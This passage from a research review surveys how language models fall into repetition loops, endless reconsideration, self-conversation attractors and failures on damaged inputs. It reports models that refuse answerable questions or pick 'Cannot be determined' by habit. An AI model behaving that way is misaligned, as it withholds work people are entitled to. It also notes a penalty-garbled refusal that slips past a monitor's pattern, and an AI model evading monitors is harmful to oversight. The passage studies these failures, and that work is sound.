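| Gemma 4 26B | Three groups of neurons switched off | 9 | 6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1,062 neurons switched off | 13 | 3 |

Loops fell from 46 to 12 in total, and scores on general benchmarks did not change measurably. But editing "a few neurons" was enough only in the two small models. In the 26B model, the chosen edit did no better than random edits of the same size.

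Reversing the single neuron mentioned in the title also worked less well on new replies. In E2B, it removed all 13 loops from the 128 replies used to choose the edit, but on 96 new replies it only reduced loops from six to four, fixing five and causing three. The two-neuron version removed more loops but left some lists less complete.

The method did not find a common loop mechanism either. The ranking of the most important neurons changed greatly from one loop to another, even for the same prompt. A neuron can therefore help sustain one loop without controlling looping in general.

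Removing repetition also does not guarantee a finished answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, editing 100 neurons stopped the repetition in 111 of 181 looping replies, but 54 of those 111 still ran to the token limit. Extra training against loops removed the repetition from all 181, but 113 still reached the limit, a failure that counting only loops would miss.

### The side effects of repetition penalties

Developers often use a simpler remedy, a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. In the Gemma experiments, a penalty of 1.15 (1.00 means no penalty) reduced loops in several cases and left code intact. At 1.30, the E4B model ran to the length limit in 22 of 30 attempts at a Rust programming task while its code got steadily worse. After using the correct command "writeln!" several times, it switched to "writable!", which does not exist.

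Code must repeat exact words, so a repetition penalty harms it much as Kamijo and colleagues' blocking of preferred words did. The penalty can also damage fixed phrases in ordinary language. At a penalty of 1.30, the refusal "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus". A monitor searching for the usual wording would miss this slightly garbled version of a regular output state. The damage isn't universal, since the 31B model passed the same Rust test, but that test used only one prompt.

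### Loops and endless reconsideration

When allowed longer replies, the two larger Gemma models often moved from tight loops to what the researchers call doom looping. In replies thousands of tokens long, the 31B model repeatedly proposed an episode title, questioned it and started again. Some of these replies eventually settled into exact repetition, while others kept changing their wording until they reached the length limit. The edits suppressed exact repetition but did not provide the missing title.

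Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, separate these two kinds of behaviour in a classification from September 2026:

| State | Definition |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | The model answers without reconsidering, whether or not it is right |
| Effective reflection | A limited amount of reconsideration helps the model reach an answer |
| Excessive reflection | The model keeps returning to similar points and adds little |
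| Persistent looping | The model repeats identical content and doesn't stop within the token limit |

Their monitor estimates the current state from the trend in how much attention goes to the prompt, how similarly the model attends to the same words in the prompt and in its own text, and how much it has written so far. Its accuracy score averaged 89.8% across five models, on inputs that included some designed to cause runaway replies. Shifting attention back towards its normal pattern lowered the loop rate by 9.8 percentage points on average, which is better evidence that attention contributes to loops than a correlation alone would be.

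The distinction is useful because a repetition detector can miss a model that rephrases the same doubt for 10,000 tokens. But the high score doesn't show that the four states are naturally separate, because the classifier must choose one of them. Length is also a strong predictor, because a long reply is less likely to be a direct answer. Excessive reflection can also turn into looping, so the boundary between them may depend on how much the wording still varies.

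### Agents that repeat a failed call

The same feedback can operate between separate steps of a task. An agent is a model that calls outside tools, such as a search function, and the software around it usually records each call and its result in the context. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found that seeing the error message from a failed call made six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, more likely to try the call again, when it should have made them less likely to.

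Gumaan gave each model the same prepared mistakes and compared the probability of making a call before and after that call's failure appeared in the context. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed call rose from 6% to 54%. Under greedy decoding, the models generated that exact call in 19% of cases after the failure appeared and in none before.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't mention success or failure. This splits the change in log-probability into two parts:

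total change = effect of the call's text + effect of learning that it failed.

The text alone accounted for 83% of the effect. Information that the call had failed slightly lowered the probability of a repeat in one type of task and slightly raised it in the other. Telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

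Deleting the failed attempt from the context increased exact repeats to 2.6 times their usual rate. The context was then the same as before the attempt, so the model tended to make the same choice again. An agent can therefore repeat itself either because the failed call is in its context or because nothing in its context has changed. These models are tiny by current standards, and the size of the effect may be very different in the models companies use for agents.

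### One state or several

Exact loops look most like a single state once they have started. The next token becomes nearly certain, with no realistic alternatives, and even a stronger model may continue the pattern. This happens in mathematics, literary reviews and lists, which is good evidence that the behavior is general and persistent.

The causes are much less uniform. A loop can start with a step the model never learned, a mistake it keeps making, a fact it cannot recall or a calculation full of repeating digits. Temperature affects statement loops and number loops differently, and the neurons involved vary from loop to loop. The term "loop" is therefore useful for describing a kind of output, but it does little to identify what went wrong. Endless reconsideration is better treated as a separate but related state that sometimes leads to a loop.

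The number of loops found depends on how a loop is defined. In the same 400 replies from Qwen3.5-4B, a detector for repeated passages found 181 loops, while one that required exact repetition at the end of the reply or several identical lines in a row found 74.

Most of these prompts were clean and readable, so a loop by itself is weak evidence of corrupted input. Under greedy decoding, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B looped in 54% of its replies to AIME problems. That is more than twice the rate of extreme repetition that Eshra and colleagues found when they gave it random tokens, though the two studies defined repetition differently. Phi-4-reasoning showed the opposite pattern, looping on 43% of the AIME problems and all of the random-token prompts. Anyone using loops to detect unusual input would first need to measure how often the particular model loops on normal input.

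## Long runs in which models read their own output

An agent that repeats a failed call is partly reacting to its own earlier text. Some researchers go further and feed a model almost nothing but its own output, by having it rewrite the same passage repeatedly or talk to a copy of itself. The researchers add no noise, but small oddities can build up until the input is very unlike anything a user would send. These runs last much longer than a single reply, so they are useful for testing whether a state persists. However, the text usually stays fluent, and many of the states it settles into are recurring styles or subjects rather than failures.

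### Attractors, fixed points and cycles

Suppose a model rewrites "The boat left early" as "The ship departed early", and then rewrites that as "The boat left early". If it always gives the same output for the same input, it will alternate between the two sentences forever in a two-step cycle. A sentence that the model returns unchanged is a fixed point. A cycle or fixed point is an attractor if other starting texts also lead to it. For example, the two-step cycle would be an attractor if "The vessel set off early" also led to it. The starting texts that lead to an attractor make up its basin.

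A model that samples its words rarely returns to exactly the same text, so researchers use "attractor" more loosely to mean a group of similar texts that many runs enter and stay in.

### Repeated paraphrasing

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences. Each model paraphrased a sentence, then paraphrased the result, and so on for 15 rounds. In each round it wrote ten candidates, and the most probable one became the input to the next round.

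The texts soon began to alternate between two versions. In one example, GPT-4o mini described a Senate rule as a "safeguard" against "dominating" the minority, then as a "protection" against "overpowering" it, and then went back to the first pair of words. To measure this, the researchers compared each paraphrase with the one two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − (1/(M − 2)) × Σ_{i=3}^{M} d(T_i, T_{i−2}).

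T_i is the paraphrase from round i, M is the number of rounds, and d is the share of the text that has to change to turn one version into the other. If every paraphrase is identical to the one two rounds before, τ is 1. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A single paraphrase typically changed about 68% of the text. If versions two rounds apart differed by that much, τ would be about 0.32.

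A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so τ alone can't distinguish a cycle from a fixed point. But when the researchers compared the versions from all the rounds, the even-numbered ones resembled each other and so did the odd-numbered ones, as they would in a two-step cycle.

Several attempts to break the cycle only weakened it:

| Change | τ before | τ after |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt that demands more varied grammar | 0.80 | 0.67 |
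| Synonyms for 5% of the text after each round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Random insertions and deletions in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapped words in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Switching at random between four prompts and alternating between four models did not stop the cycle either. Higher temperatures made the versions differ more, but the cycle continued until the text became nonsense. Choosing less probable candidates weakened the cycle further but lost some of the meaning.

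According to Wang and colleagues, the cycle occurs because paraphrasing is reversible. A sentence is always a good paraphrase of its own paraphrase, so the model can always return to it. The models also became more confident in a few versions as the rounds went on. Other reversible tasks gave similar results, with a τ of 0.87 for translating back and forth and 0.86 for polishing a text. When the prompt showed the previous version as well as the current one and asked for something different from both, the cycle grew to three steps. This fits the explanation well, because the closest version still allowed was the one before those two.

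The cycle is good evidence of persistence, since it continued despite new damage in every round. But passing on only the highest-probability candidate probably helped it form, and the alternating sentences were mostly acceptable paraphrases rather than failures.

### Conversations between copies of a model

Models in a conversation don't have to preserve the meaning of what they read. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) define an attractor state as a stable set of behaviours that conversations settle into whatever the topic. They had two copies of a model debate 20 controversial subjects for 20 turns, one copy in favour and one against. They then converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared where the conversations ended.

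The conversations began in much the same region and moved apart, with each model's conversations moving towards a different region. The models also ended up with different conversational styles, according to another model that rated every turn from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the conversation itself (0.33, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5). Grok 4.1 kept arguing and rarely agreed (0.12), while Nemotron 3 Nano agreed emphatically (0.84). The same regions reappeared when the researchers removed the opposing roles, and selected debates ended in similar places when repeated with three random seeds.

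One of the measures is much weaker evidence than it seems. Ko and Geiping report a separation score above 1 for every model and conclude that the regions are distinct. Written out for model A and the model B whose endings are closest, the score is

S = (W_A + W_B + D²) / W_A,

where W is the spread of a model's own endings and D is the distance between the two models' average endings. This is above 1 for any pair of models, and it would be 2 if both had exactly the same endings. Four of the eight published scores are below 2. The plotted endings and the ratings of manner are better reasons to believe that the models differ.

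The claim that endings don't depend on the topic also needs some care, because the researchers subtracted the average response on each topic before making comparisons, which removes much of the topic's influence. Their results show that a model has a consistent effect on the endings across topics, but the topic may still matter a great deal.

When two different models talked to each other, they ended about 24% closer together on average than when each talked to a copy of itself. Claude Haiku moved least in response to its partners and made them talk more about the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano moved most.

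These states are styles of conversation, but some conversations do collapse. Anthropic reported in 2025 that conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to little more than symbols. Alexander (2025) suggests in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* that a bias too small to notice in one reply grows as each reply builds on the last. For example, if every reply strengthened a tendency by 10%, it would be about 17 times as strong after 30 replies. This resembles the feedback that sustains a repetition loop, but it affects subject and tone instead of exact words.

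### Forum experiments and the Olmo checkpoints

Forum users have informally tried this with many more models. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post from early 2026, describes 30-turn conversations between two copies of the same model, started with an opening such as "talk about anything". GPT-5.2 tended to design things. In one conversation, its two copies revised a "Growth Contract" up to version 3.1 and asked each other for personal details that neither could supply. Some Grok 4.1 Fast conversations became increasingly sexual, which the experimenter hadn't often seen in other models.

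In *mapping llm attractor states*, Bricknell (2026) tried to map the states of a single model and test how well they resist disturbance. According to Ko and Geiping, Bricknell found distinct clusters in DeepSeek-V3 that were predictable from the opening conversation.

These are small hobby projects, with few repeats per model and no fixed definition of an ending. In a single run, Claude Opus 4.5 said that it had been a human all along. That reply began with a label like the one that marks a user's turn in a chat template, so the model may just have been continuing a transcript.

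The experimenter suspects that long self-conversation generally moves a model so far from its chat training that it behaves like a base model again. Olmo models can be used to test this because their developer publishes checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. In the experimenter's runs, early checkpoints repeated tokens much as a base model does, and later ones were more coherent.

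Because repetitive text shrinks more, file compression gives a rough check for repetition. For Claude, GPT-5.2 and Kimi models, the saved conversations were usually 10 to 12 times larger before compression than after.

| Training stage | Olmo 3 32B Think | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example replies | 17 to 54, in 13 runs | 20 |
| Training on preferred replies | 16 | 17 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15 to 17 | 15 |

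The later stages were less repetitive, as the experimenter observed. But in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the ratio rose from 22 to 46 during the first stage, with a peak of 57. If the models were returning to base behaviour, more chat training should have made them less repetitive throughout. The runs also did not include the base model, which is the most obvious comparison, so the question remains open.

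### How much text it takes to move a settled loop

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, tested how firmly a run stays where it has settled, which none of these conversations show. In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini continued a text for 30 steps, adding about 600 characters each time, and could see only the last 12,000 characters. At step 15, Kaplanski inserted a passage from late in another run, so the new text resembled something the loop might have written itself.

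A program then sorted the runs into 12 clusters by the meaning of their last 4,000 characters. Kaplanski compared each run's final cluster with that of an undisturbed run from the same opening, using 200 runs for each amount of text.

| Injected tokens | Ended in a different cluster from the undisturbed run | Excess over chance, in percentage points | Changed cluster at once and ended in the new one |
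|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 7 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16 | 7.0% |
| 80 | 57.5% | 23 | 3.5% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27 | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32 | 16.0% |

Kaplanski estimates that a disturbance of about 40 tokens, or two sentences, is enough to make half of the runs end in a different cluster. But two undisturbed runs from the same opening also ended in different clusters 35% of the time, because of random word choice. The estimate is imprecise too, with a margin of error from 8.5 to 242 tokens. The openings came from only five groups, which reacted very differently.

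Many of the immediate moves didn't last. With 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster at the injection. By the end, 32 of them were still in the new cluster, 13 had returned to the old one and 24 had moved to a third. So 56 runs, or 28%, changed cluster at the injection and ended outside their original cluster. The paper gives 36% for this, which can't be right if only 34.5% moved at the injection.

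The share that moved and stayed was 39.5% instead of 16% with a clustering method that sets the number of clusters automatically. That method found only two large clusters in similar runs from another experiment, so some of the moves between the 12 clusters may be small shifts within one broad state.

### Whether a longer memory makes the move last

Kaplanski then removed the 12,000-character limit, so that the model could see the whole run, and tried larger injections.

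| Injected tokens | Changed cluster at the injection | Outside the original cluster at step 29 | In the new cluster at step 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 31% | 18% |
| 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 69% | 41% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 74% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% |

When Kaplanski continued the runs with the three largest injections to step 79, between 46% and 53% were in the new cluster. A single large injection can therefore redirect a run for a long time. But the immediate change is nearly automatic at these sizes, because the injected text fills the 4,000-character window that the program examines. The figures also don't subtract the runs that would have left their original cluster without an injection.

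Kaplanski concludes that whether a move lasts depends on memory, and that a loop with limited memory recovers because the injected text soon drops out of it. The paper's numbers don't support this for injections of up to 400 tokens, the largest it tested with limited memory. An injection of 400 tokens takes up about 1,600 characters, and the model adds about 8,400 more by the end of the run, so the injection should still be within the last 12,000 characters, which the memory holds.

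The difference between the two experiments also appears too early for the memory limit to have caused it. At 400 tokens, 34.5% of the limited runs changed cluster at the injection, compared with 68% of the unlimited ones, although the limit hadn't yet removed any text. After that, the two groups behaved similarly, with 46% of the limited runs that changed cluster and 43% of the unlimited ones ending in the new cluster. Much of the gap at the injection may come from sorting each experiment into its own set of clusters. The comparison at 400 tokens therefore doesn't show that a memory limit matters, though it could for larger injections or longer runs.

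### When injected text replaces the old text

The rule for building the next input has a much clearer effect in loops that keep only the latest output. Kaplanski ran two of these, one that paraphrased the text and one that summarised and negated it. Replacing an output with injected text changed the final cluster in at least 90% of runs. This is expected, because the injected text became the model's entire input.

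To separate this effect from the model's own reaction, Kaplanski showed the model the injected text for one step only and kept the output it wrote in response. These are the shares of runs that ended in a different cluster after 200 injected tokens, with 50 runs per condition:

| Loop | Injected text written into the loop | Injected text shown for one step |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text and keep all recent output | 70% | 36% |
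| Paraphrase and keep only the latest output | 98% | 18% |
| Summarise, negate and keep only the latest output | 92% | 12% |

The two loops that seemed most fragile were the most stable once their own text survived. An agent that regularly replaces its history with a summary could have the same weakness, since any stray text in the summary replaces the original record.

Shortening an agent's history can also cause repetition. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a loop when an agent repeats an earlier action and receives the same result. Agents looped even with their full history, but did so much more often when the software compressed it. Training on pairs of examples from the agent's own runs cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1%.

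### Random words and corrupted prompts

Kaplanski came closest to testing a corrupted prompt by injecting 70 random English words. In the loop that continued a text, 18% of these runs ended in a different cluster from the undisturbed run, compared with 24% for an off-topic paragraph and 54% for a passage from another run. The first two figures are below the 35% expected by chance in the larger experiment, so there is no sign that random words moved this loop.

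Dialogues between a simulated user and a helper changed more, with 54% ending elsewhere after random words and 76% after an off-topic paragraph. But when the amount of off-topic text was varied, 62% ended elsewhere after five tokens and 58% after 400. If the injected text were causing the change, more of it should have had a greater effect, so much of the change is probably ordinary drift.

A model partway through such a run has thousands of characters of readable text to continue, which may be why it can ignore 70 stray words. When a user sends a garbled prompt, the model has no other text to continue. Kaplanski also injected only correctly spelled random words, so the experiment did not test scrambled letters or defective tokens.

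In the continuation loop, the clusters mostly correspond to styles, such as sentimental stories, policy discussion and technical tutorials, and their labels don't record whether the model looped, refused or made things up. These runs can therefore show that a model holds a style for dozens of steps, but they can't be used to predict what it will do with a damaged request. Nearly all the numbers come from GPT-4o mini, so they may not carry over to newer models.

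### Whether the lack of new information forces convergence

A loop that receives nothing from outside might settle down whatever model is in it. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, and each output replaces the last, the run must eventually repeat itself, because the number of texts below any given length is finite. But there are so many possible texts that the first repeat could be extremely far off, so this doesn't explain a two-step cycle within 15 rounds.

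Some loops also fail to settle during the experiment. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this depended on the prompt. With one prompt the loop contracted towards a stable meaning, while with another it kept wandering and formed no lasting clusters. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), most conversations between two models ended with each copying the other's last message, but 15 ran for all 25 turns without a repetitive loop. Loops that have not settled might still do so in longer runs. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports a collapse in meaning when groups of three models interacted for 200 rounds without an outside task, though with only three runs per condition.

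The set-up can't explain the state a run ends in, either. Ko and Geiping gave every model the same topics and instructions, and the models still developed different styles.

Outside input does not reliably prevent settling either. Wang and colleagues changed 5% of the text at random after every round, and the cycle continued. The agents in *DeLoop* could obtain new information by trying a different action, but they often repeated actions whose results they already had. But random edits and repeated results contain little that a model can use. A stronger test would add a relevant new fact every few rounds and compare the run with an otherwise identical one without those facts.

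## Failure counts from document, speech and question-answering tasks

Some researchers who test models on practical tasks record how many outputs fail and how. Their inputs are difficult for ordinary reasons, such as poor handwriting, a very long conversation or a source that contradicts itself. Because these researchers score every output, their results can show what share of the failures falls into the regular states. In the clearest case, a handwriting test, that share was very small.

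### Handwriting and scanned pages

*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (Yaqoob, Azfar and Khan, 2026) reports two tests on 2,465 images, each showing one handwritten line of Urdu. In the first, models transcribed the line. In the second, they also received a faulty transcription from Tesseract, an older text-recognition program, and had to correct it. The character error rate is the number of single-character edits needed to fix a transcription, divided by the length of the correct text.

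| Model | Character error rate, transcribing | Refusals, transcribing | Loops, transcribing | Loops, correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65% | 0 | 1.66% | 3.37% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49% | 0 | 0.81% | 1.42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27% | 5 images | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 17% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The noisy text may not have doubled the rate of looping, because the two tests used different detectors. The first flagged phrases of one to four words repeated at least three times in a row, while the second flagged phrases of two to four words that occurred at least three times anywhere in the output.

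Loops explain little of the failure in either test. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got most of the text wrong, but it looped on fewer than one line in fifty and never refused or returned a blank when transcribing. Nearly all its bad output was other kinds of wrong text, which the researchers did not classify further. InternVL3.5-8B wrote fluent Urdu unrelated to the image. Its error rate was 106%, worse than the 100% that a blank reply would score.

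Claude Sonnet 5 declined to transcribe five lines, saying each time in English that the handwriting was too hard to read. It declined again when the researchers repeated each request once without changes. The researchers found these lines unusually hard even for a fluent reader. In the second test, which used a different prompt, the model transcribed all five, but the published averages imply that it got roughly 45% of the characters in them wrong, so declining earlier was reasonable.

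Truly empty replies were rare. When correcting Tesseract's text, Claude and Gemini each left one line blank. With text from a better recognition program, Claude left two blank and Gemini one. A token limit caused far more failures. In the first run, the limit was 128 tokens, and Claude's hidden reasoning used all of them on 294 images, or 12% of the total. When the researchers raised the limit to 1,024, Claude gave a usable reply or a refusal for every one of those images.

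The commercial models had the fewest serious failures, but Yaqoob and colleagues do not claim to know why. The models that corrected text best also came from different families and ran on different systems. The Qwen models were compressed to four bits per weight and capped at 128 tokens. Any of these differences could have affected the loop rate.

### Training a model not to loop

*DharmaOCR* counts loops on 496 pages of printed and handwritten Brazilian Portuguese. It calls a reply degenerate only if the reply reaches the token limit and contains repeated passages, so a loop that ends before the limit doesn't count. The researchers trained five models in two stages, first on correct transcriptions and then on pairs of better and worse ones.

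| Model | Degenerate before training | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 16.1% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.6% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.4% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.6% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.4% or 0.6% |

The paper gives both figures for the last entry. It reports no loop rates for commercial models.

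Training on correct transcriptions did not always reduce looping. Qwen2.5-VL-3B looped more after the first stage, even though its transcription score rose from 0.55 to 0.82 out of 1. A lighter form of the training, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, raised Gemma's loop rate to 52%. So neither loop rate nor transcription quality reliably predicts the other.

The second stage used direct preference optimization, a method that compares two outputs for the same page. Its loss for one pair is

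L = −log σ(β × [log(π(good)/π₀(good)) − log(π(bad)/π₀(bad))]).

π is the probability the model in training gives to a whole transcription, and π₀ is the probability given by a fixed copy of the model made before this stage. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls when the good transcription gains probability relative to the bad one. The researchers deliberately kept looping outputs among the bad examples, so this stage penalised loops directly, which imitating correct transcriptions does not do because those transcriptions contain no loops.

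This stage cut the rate by 59% on average compared with the first stage alone. Some of the individual figures rest on very few pages, since 0.2% of 496 is a single page. Nanonets-OCR2-3B, which had the largest reduction, went from eight degenerate pages to one. Even a few loops can add a lot of running time, because each one continues until it reaches the limit. In some of the paper's scenarios, replacing looping requests with ordinary ones would cut total running time by more than 42%.

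### Speech models that fall silent and then talk gibberish

Models can also collapse on clean input if a conversation lasts long enough. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (Kim, Godiva and colleagues, 2026) tested models that listen and speak at the same time. In 40 replays per model, the model heard one side of a recorded human conversation for up to an hour. In 40 live sessions of up to 20 minutes, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote replies that a speech program read aloud to the model.

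To find gibberish, the researchers divided each conversation into one-minute pieces. Gemini read the text of every piece with at least three words and labelled it gibberish if it was mostly impossible to interpret as English. Repetitive, off-topic or false speech didn't count if it was still understandable. In a check on 40 clips, Gemini agreed with the majority of eight human listeners on 36. In the other four, the listeners heard gibberish that Gemini had missed.

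The table shows the average minute at which each failure began in two models, Moshi and PersonaPlex, and the number of runs affected out of 40. Silence means at least two consecutive minutes with fewer than three words in each minute.

| Failure | Moshi, replay | PersonaPlex, replay | Moshi, live | PersonaPlex, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 9.0 (40) | 8.2 (34) | 9.5 (28) | 7.6 (35) |
| Gibberish | 13.3 (40) | 12.9 (40) | 12.2 (40) | 11.8 (39) |
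| Repetition | 19.6 (26) | 10.3 (36) | 10.0 (5) | 7.1 (35) |

Silence usually came before gibberish, while repetition had no fixed place in the order. Gemini also rated coherence from 1 to 5. In the live sessions, the average fell to the lowest score within about ten minutes, before gibberish typically began. But silent minutes automatically scored 1, so part of this early fall came from silence rather than incoherent speech. In the replays, the fall took about 20 minutes.

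Kim and colleagues traced the gibberish to the models' limited memory. Moshi and PersonaPlex keep only the latest four minutes, so they eventually discard the first entry. When the researchers kept that entry, no test run produced gibberish. Keeping any other single early entry failed to prevent it in at least one run. The first entry received a large share of the models' attention, like the attention sink in text models that is disrupted by repeating one word many times. Gibberish also appeared when the input was only silence, so it did not depend on strange input.

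Further tests on Moshi partly separated gibberish from repetition. Keeping the first entry removed all the gibberish and cut the number of repetitive runs from 26 to 4. A repetition penalty alone removed all the repetition but left gibberish in every run. The two can still look alike, as in the output "of many of of of of a of four" from PersonaPlex.

Both models still failed in all 40 replays under a stricter rule that required three minutes of gibberish in a row. Under the same rule, the count for a third model, BayLing-Duplex, fell from 36 replays to 3, because it often fell silent after its first minute of gibberish. BayLing-Duplex keeps its whole history until it runs out of room, so losing the first entry can't explain its collapse.

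### Finance models that looped on familiar input

In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) describe a model that looped most on text resembling its training data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model on 3,500 synthetic examples of financial writing. It then looped on all 27 synthetic test inputs they inspected, which closely resembled those examples. It looped only occasionally on excerpts from real company filings, and hardly ever when the excerpt contained amounts of money. If unfamiliar input were the main cause of loops, the model should have looped least on the synthetic inputs.

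The repeated sentences were mostly accurate, but the model didn't stop. Neither a version trained on 1,000 similar examples nor one trained on 3,500 examples of mixed kinds had this problem. Li and Liu therefore suggest that the model had fitted the uniform sentence pattern too closely and had not learned when to end. This was an informal observation on one small model under greedy decoding, and some of the synthetic inputs were much shorter than the real ones. The observation shows that a model can loop on familiar input, but it doesn't rule out that unfamiliar input causes loops elsewhere.

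The version trained on 1,000 examples failed differently. Given 80 synthetic reports that contained no amounts of money, it invented an amount in every summary, while the original model did so in none. It repeated the same few phrases regardless of the input. "Operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of its 240 summaries and "USD 3.3 billion" in 37%. For a filing in which data-centre revenue had grown by 142%, it reported growth of 13% and added a revenue figure that was not in the filing. Fluent inventions usually vary with the question, but training had given this model such a strong default that it kept inventing the same phrases.

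One failure can also lower the count of another. The looping version invented amounts in 65% of its summaries, compared with 83% for the version trained on fewer examples. Li and Liu caution that much of this apparent improvement may come from loops that left no room for invented amounts.

### Refusals when the source is damaged

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested whether models refuse when a source no longer supports an answer. In the simpler version they started with 100 questions and passages that all the leading models in the study could handle. Language models then rewrote the question or the passage according to 176 detailed instructions. The rewriting introduced one of six kinds of flaw, such as a missing name or two different figures for the same revenue, at one of three intensities:

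| Intensity | Change | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A slight uncertainty that a careful reader can resolve | Answer |
| Medium | A clear gap or flaw | Refuse |
| High | A severe flaw, often a logical paradox | Refuse |

All four models had to approve each altered item, and a human expert accepted 93% of a sample. This produced 1,600 test items, spread evenly over the flaws and intensities.

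Refusal rates rose at each step from low to high, as expected if models refuse more when less usable information is left. But the test damages the meaning of passages while leaving them grammatical, readable and correctly spelled, so its results don't show how often a model would refuse scrambled letters.

Models that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to refuse more answerable questions, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two error rates. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the necessary refusals but wrongly refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. We would expect this trade-off if models differ more in their general readiness to refuse than in their ability to tell sound passages from flawed ones. The trade-off is not absolute, because Claude Sonnet 4 did comparatively well at both recognising flawed passages and identifying the flaw. It gave the right kind of refusal in 73% of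 cases, the best result, but in only 36% when the question came with several documents.

The models also overused "missing information" as a reason for refusing. They gave it in 25% of all their responses, though it was correct for only about 11% of the items. They often used it when the real problem was an ambiguity or the wrong level of detail. So even when a model is right to refuse, it can give a default reason instead of identifying the actual problem.

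### "Cannot be determined" as a habit

The prompts in *RefusalBench* included permission to refuse and a list of refusal codes. Offering the option to refuse can itself change what a model does. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, added multiple-choice refusals to the training data of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small chat model. These examples were ambiguous questions about people, for which the correct choice was the letter marked "unknown". The model then answered 2,376 school science questions, all of which had a correct answer, with and without the extra option "Cannot be determined".

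| Training | Correct without the option | Correct with the option | Chose "Cannot be determined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% | 73% | 14% |
| Fine-tuned, no added refusals | 76% | 76% | 3% |
| 1% added refusals | 77% | 34% | 63% |
| 5% added refusals | 76% | 15% | 85% |
| 7% added refusals | 75% | 4% | 95% |

The retrained models kept their knowledge of science, since they answered as well as the original when the option was absent. They had learned to pick the option whenever it appeared. Other tests also suggest that this habit depends on format. One version, trained with only 0.5% added examples, chose the option on 39% of harder science questions but never chose it in a test where it was labelled with an unfamiliar letter. Mixing several refusal formats in the training data prevented the habit. Some small models had the habit without any such training. SmolLM2-360M, for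 example, chose the option on 93% of the harder science questions.

Refusals were not always stable either. Rath ran models repeatedly on ambiguous questions without retraining them, changing only the random seed. In OLMo-2-1B, 27% of refusals turned into answers based on a stereotype, compared with 0.3% in Gemma-2-2B. A refusal from OLMo-2-1B is therefore weak evidence about the question. The models that Rath retrained all have under 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

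### Justified refusals, canned refusals and outside filters

Three different events can leave a user with a message that the system won't answer:

| Event | What produces it | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified refusal | The model lacks information it needs | Claude Sonnet 5 declines an illegible line | Restore the information and see whether the model answers |
| Canned refusal | The model follows a habit from training | A small model picks "Cannot be determined" for a science question | Keep the information and change the wording or format |
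| Outside block | Separate software stops the exchange | A provider's filter stops a string of random tokens | Look for an error code, or run the model without the filter |

The wording of a refusal alone doesn't show whether it is justified. A model can use a stock apology for a document that really is unreadable, or give a detailed but mistaken reason for refusing a clear question. Muhamed and colleagues also distinguish refusals over missing or unreliable information from refusals to produce harmful content. A garbled prompt can trigger the second kind by accident, as happened when a random string given to GPT-OSS-20B contained a sexual term.

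Blocks by filters outside the model matter most for failure counts on corrupted prompts. In the random-token study, the filter stopped 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Counting these as refusals would have made the model's response to gibberish look very consistent.

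## Consequences for robustness testing and anomaly monitoring

Failure counts from practical tasks can't show whether failures cluster, because the counts vary so much with the model, the generation cap and the definitions used. A test designed to detect clustering could answer that question.

### A test that could settle whether failures cluster

Most experiments that varied the noise level recorded only whether answers were right, while most that described kinds of failure used a single level. A better test would vary the noise and label the failures. Researchers could, for example, apply six kinds of noise at five strengths to 300 requests and sample five replies each time, for a total of 45,000 replies per model. Every request should go through every combination of kind and strength, or heavier noise might be mistaken for an effect of typos. Shuffled letters and typos do very different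 amounts of damage at the same percentage, so researchers should match strengths by their effect, for example by finding the level at which each kind of noise halves a model's accuracy.

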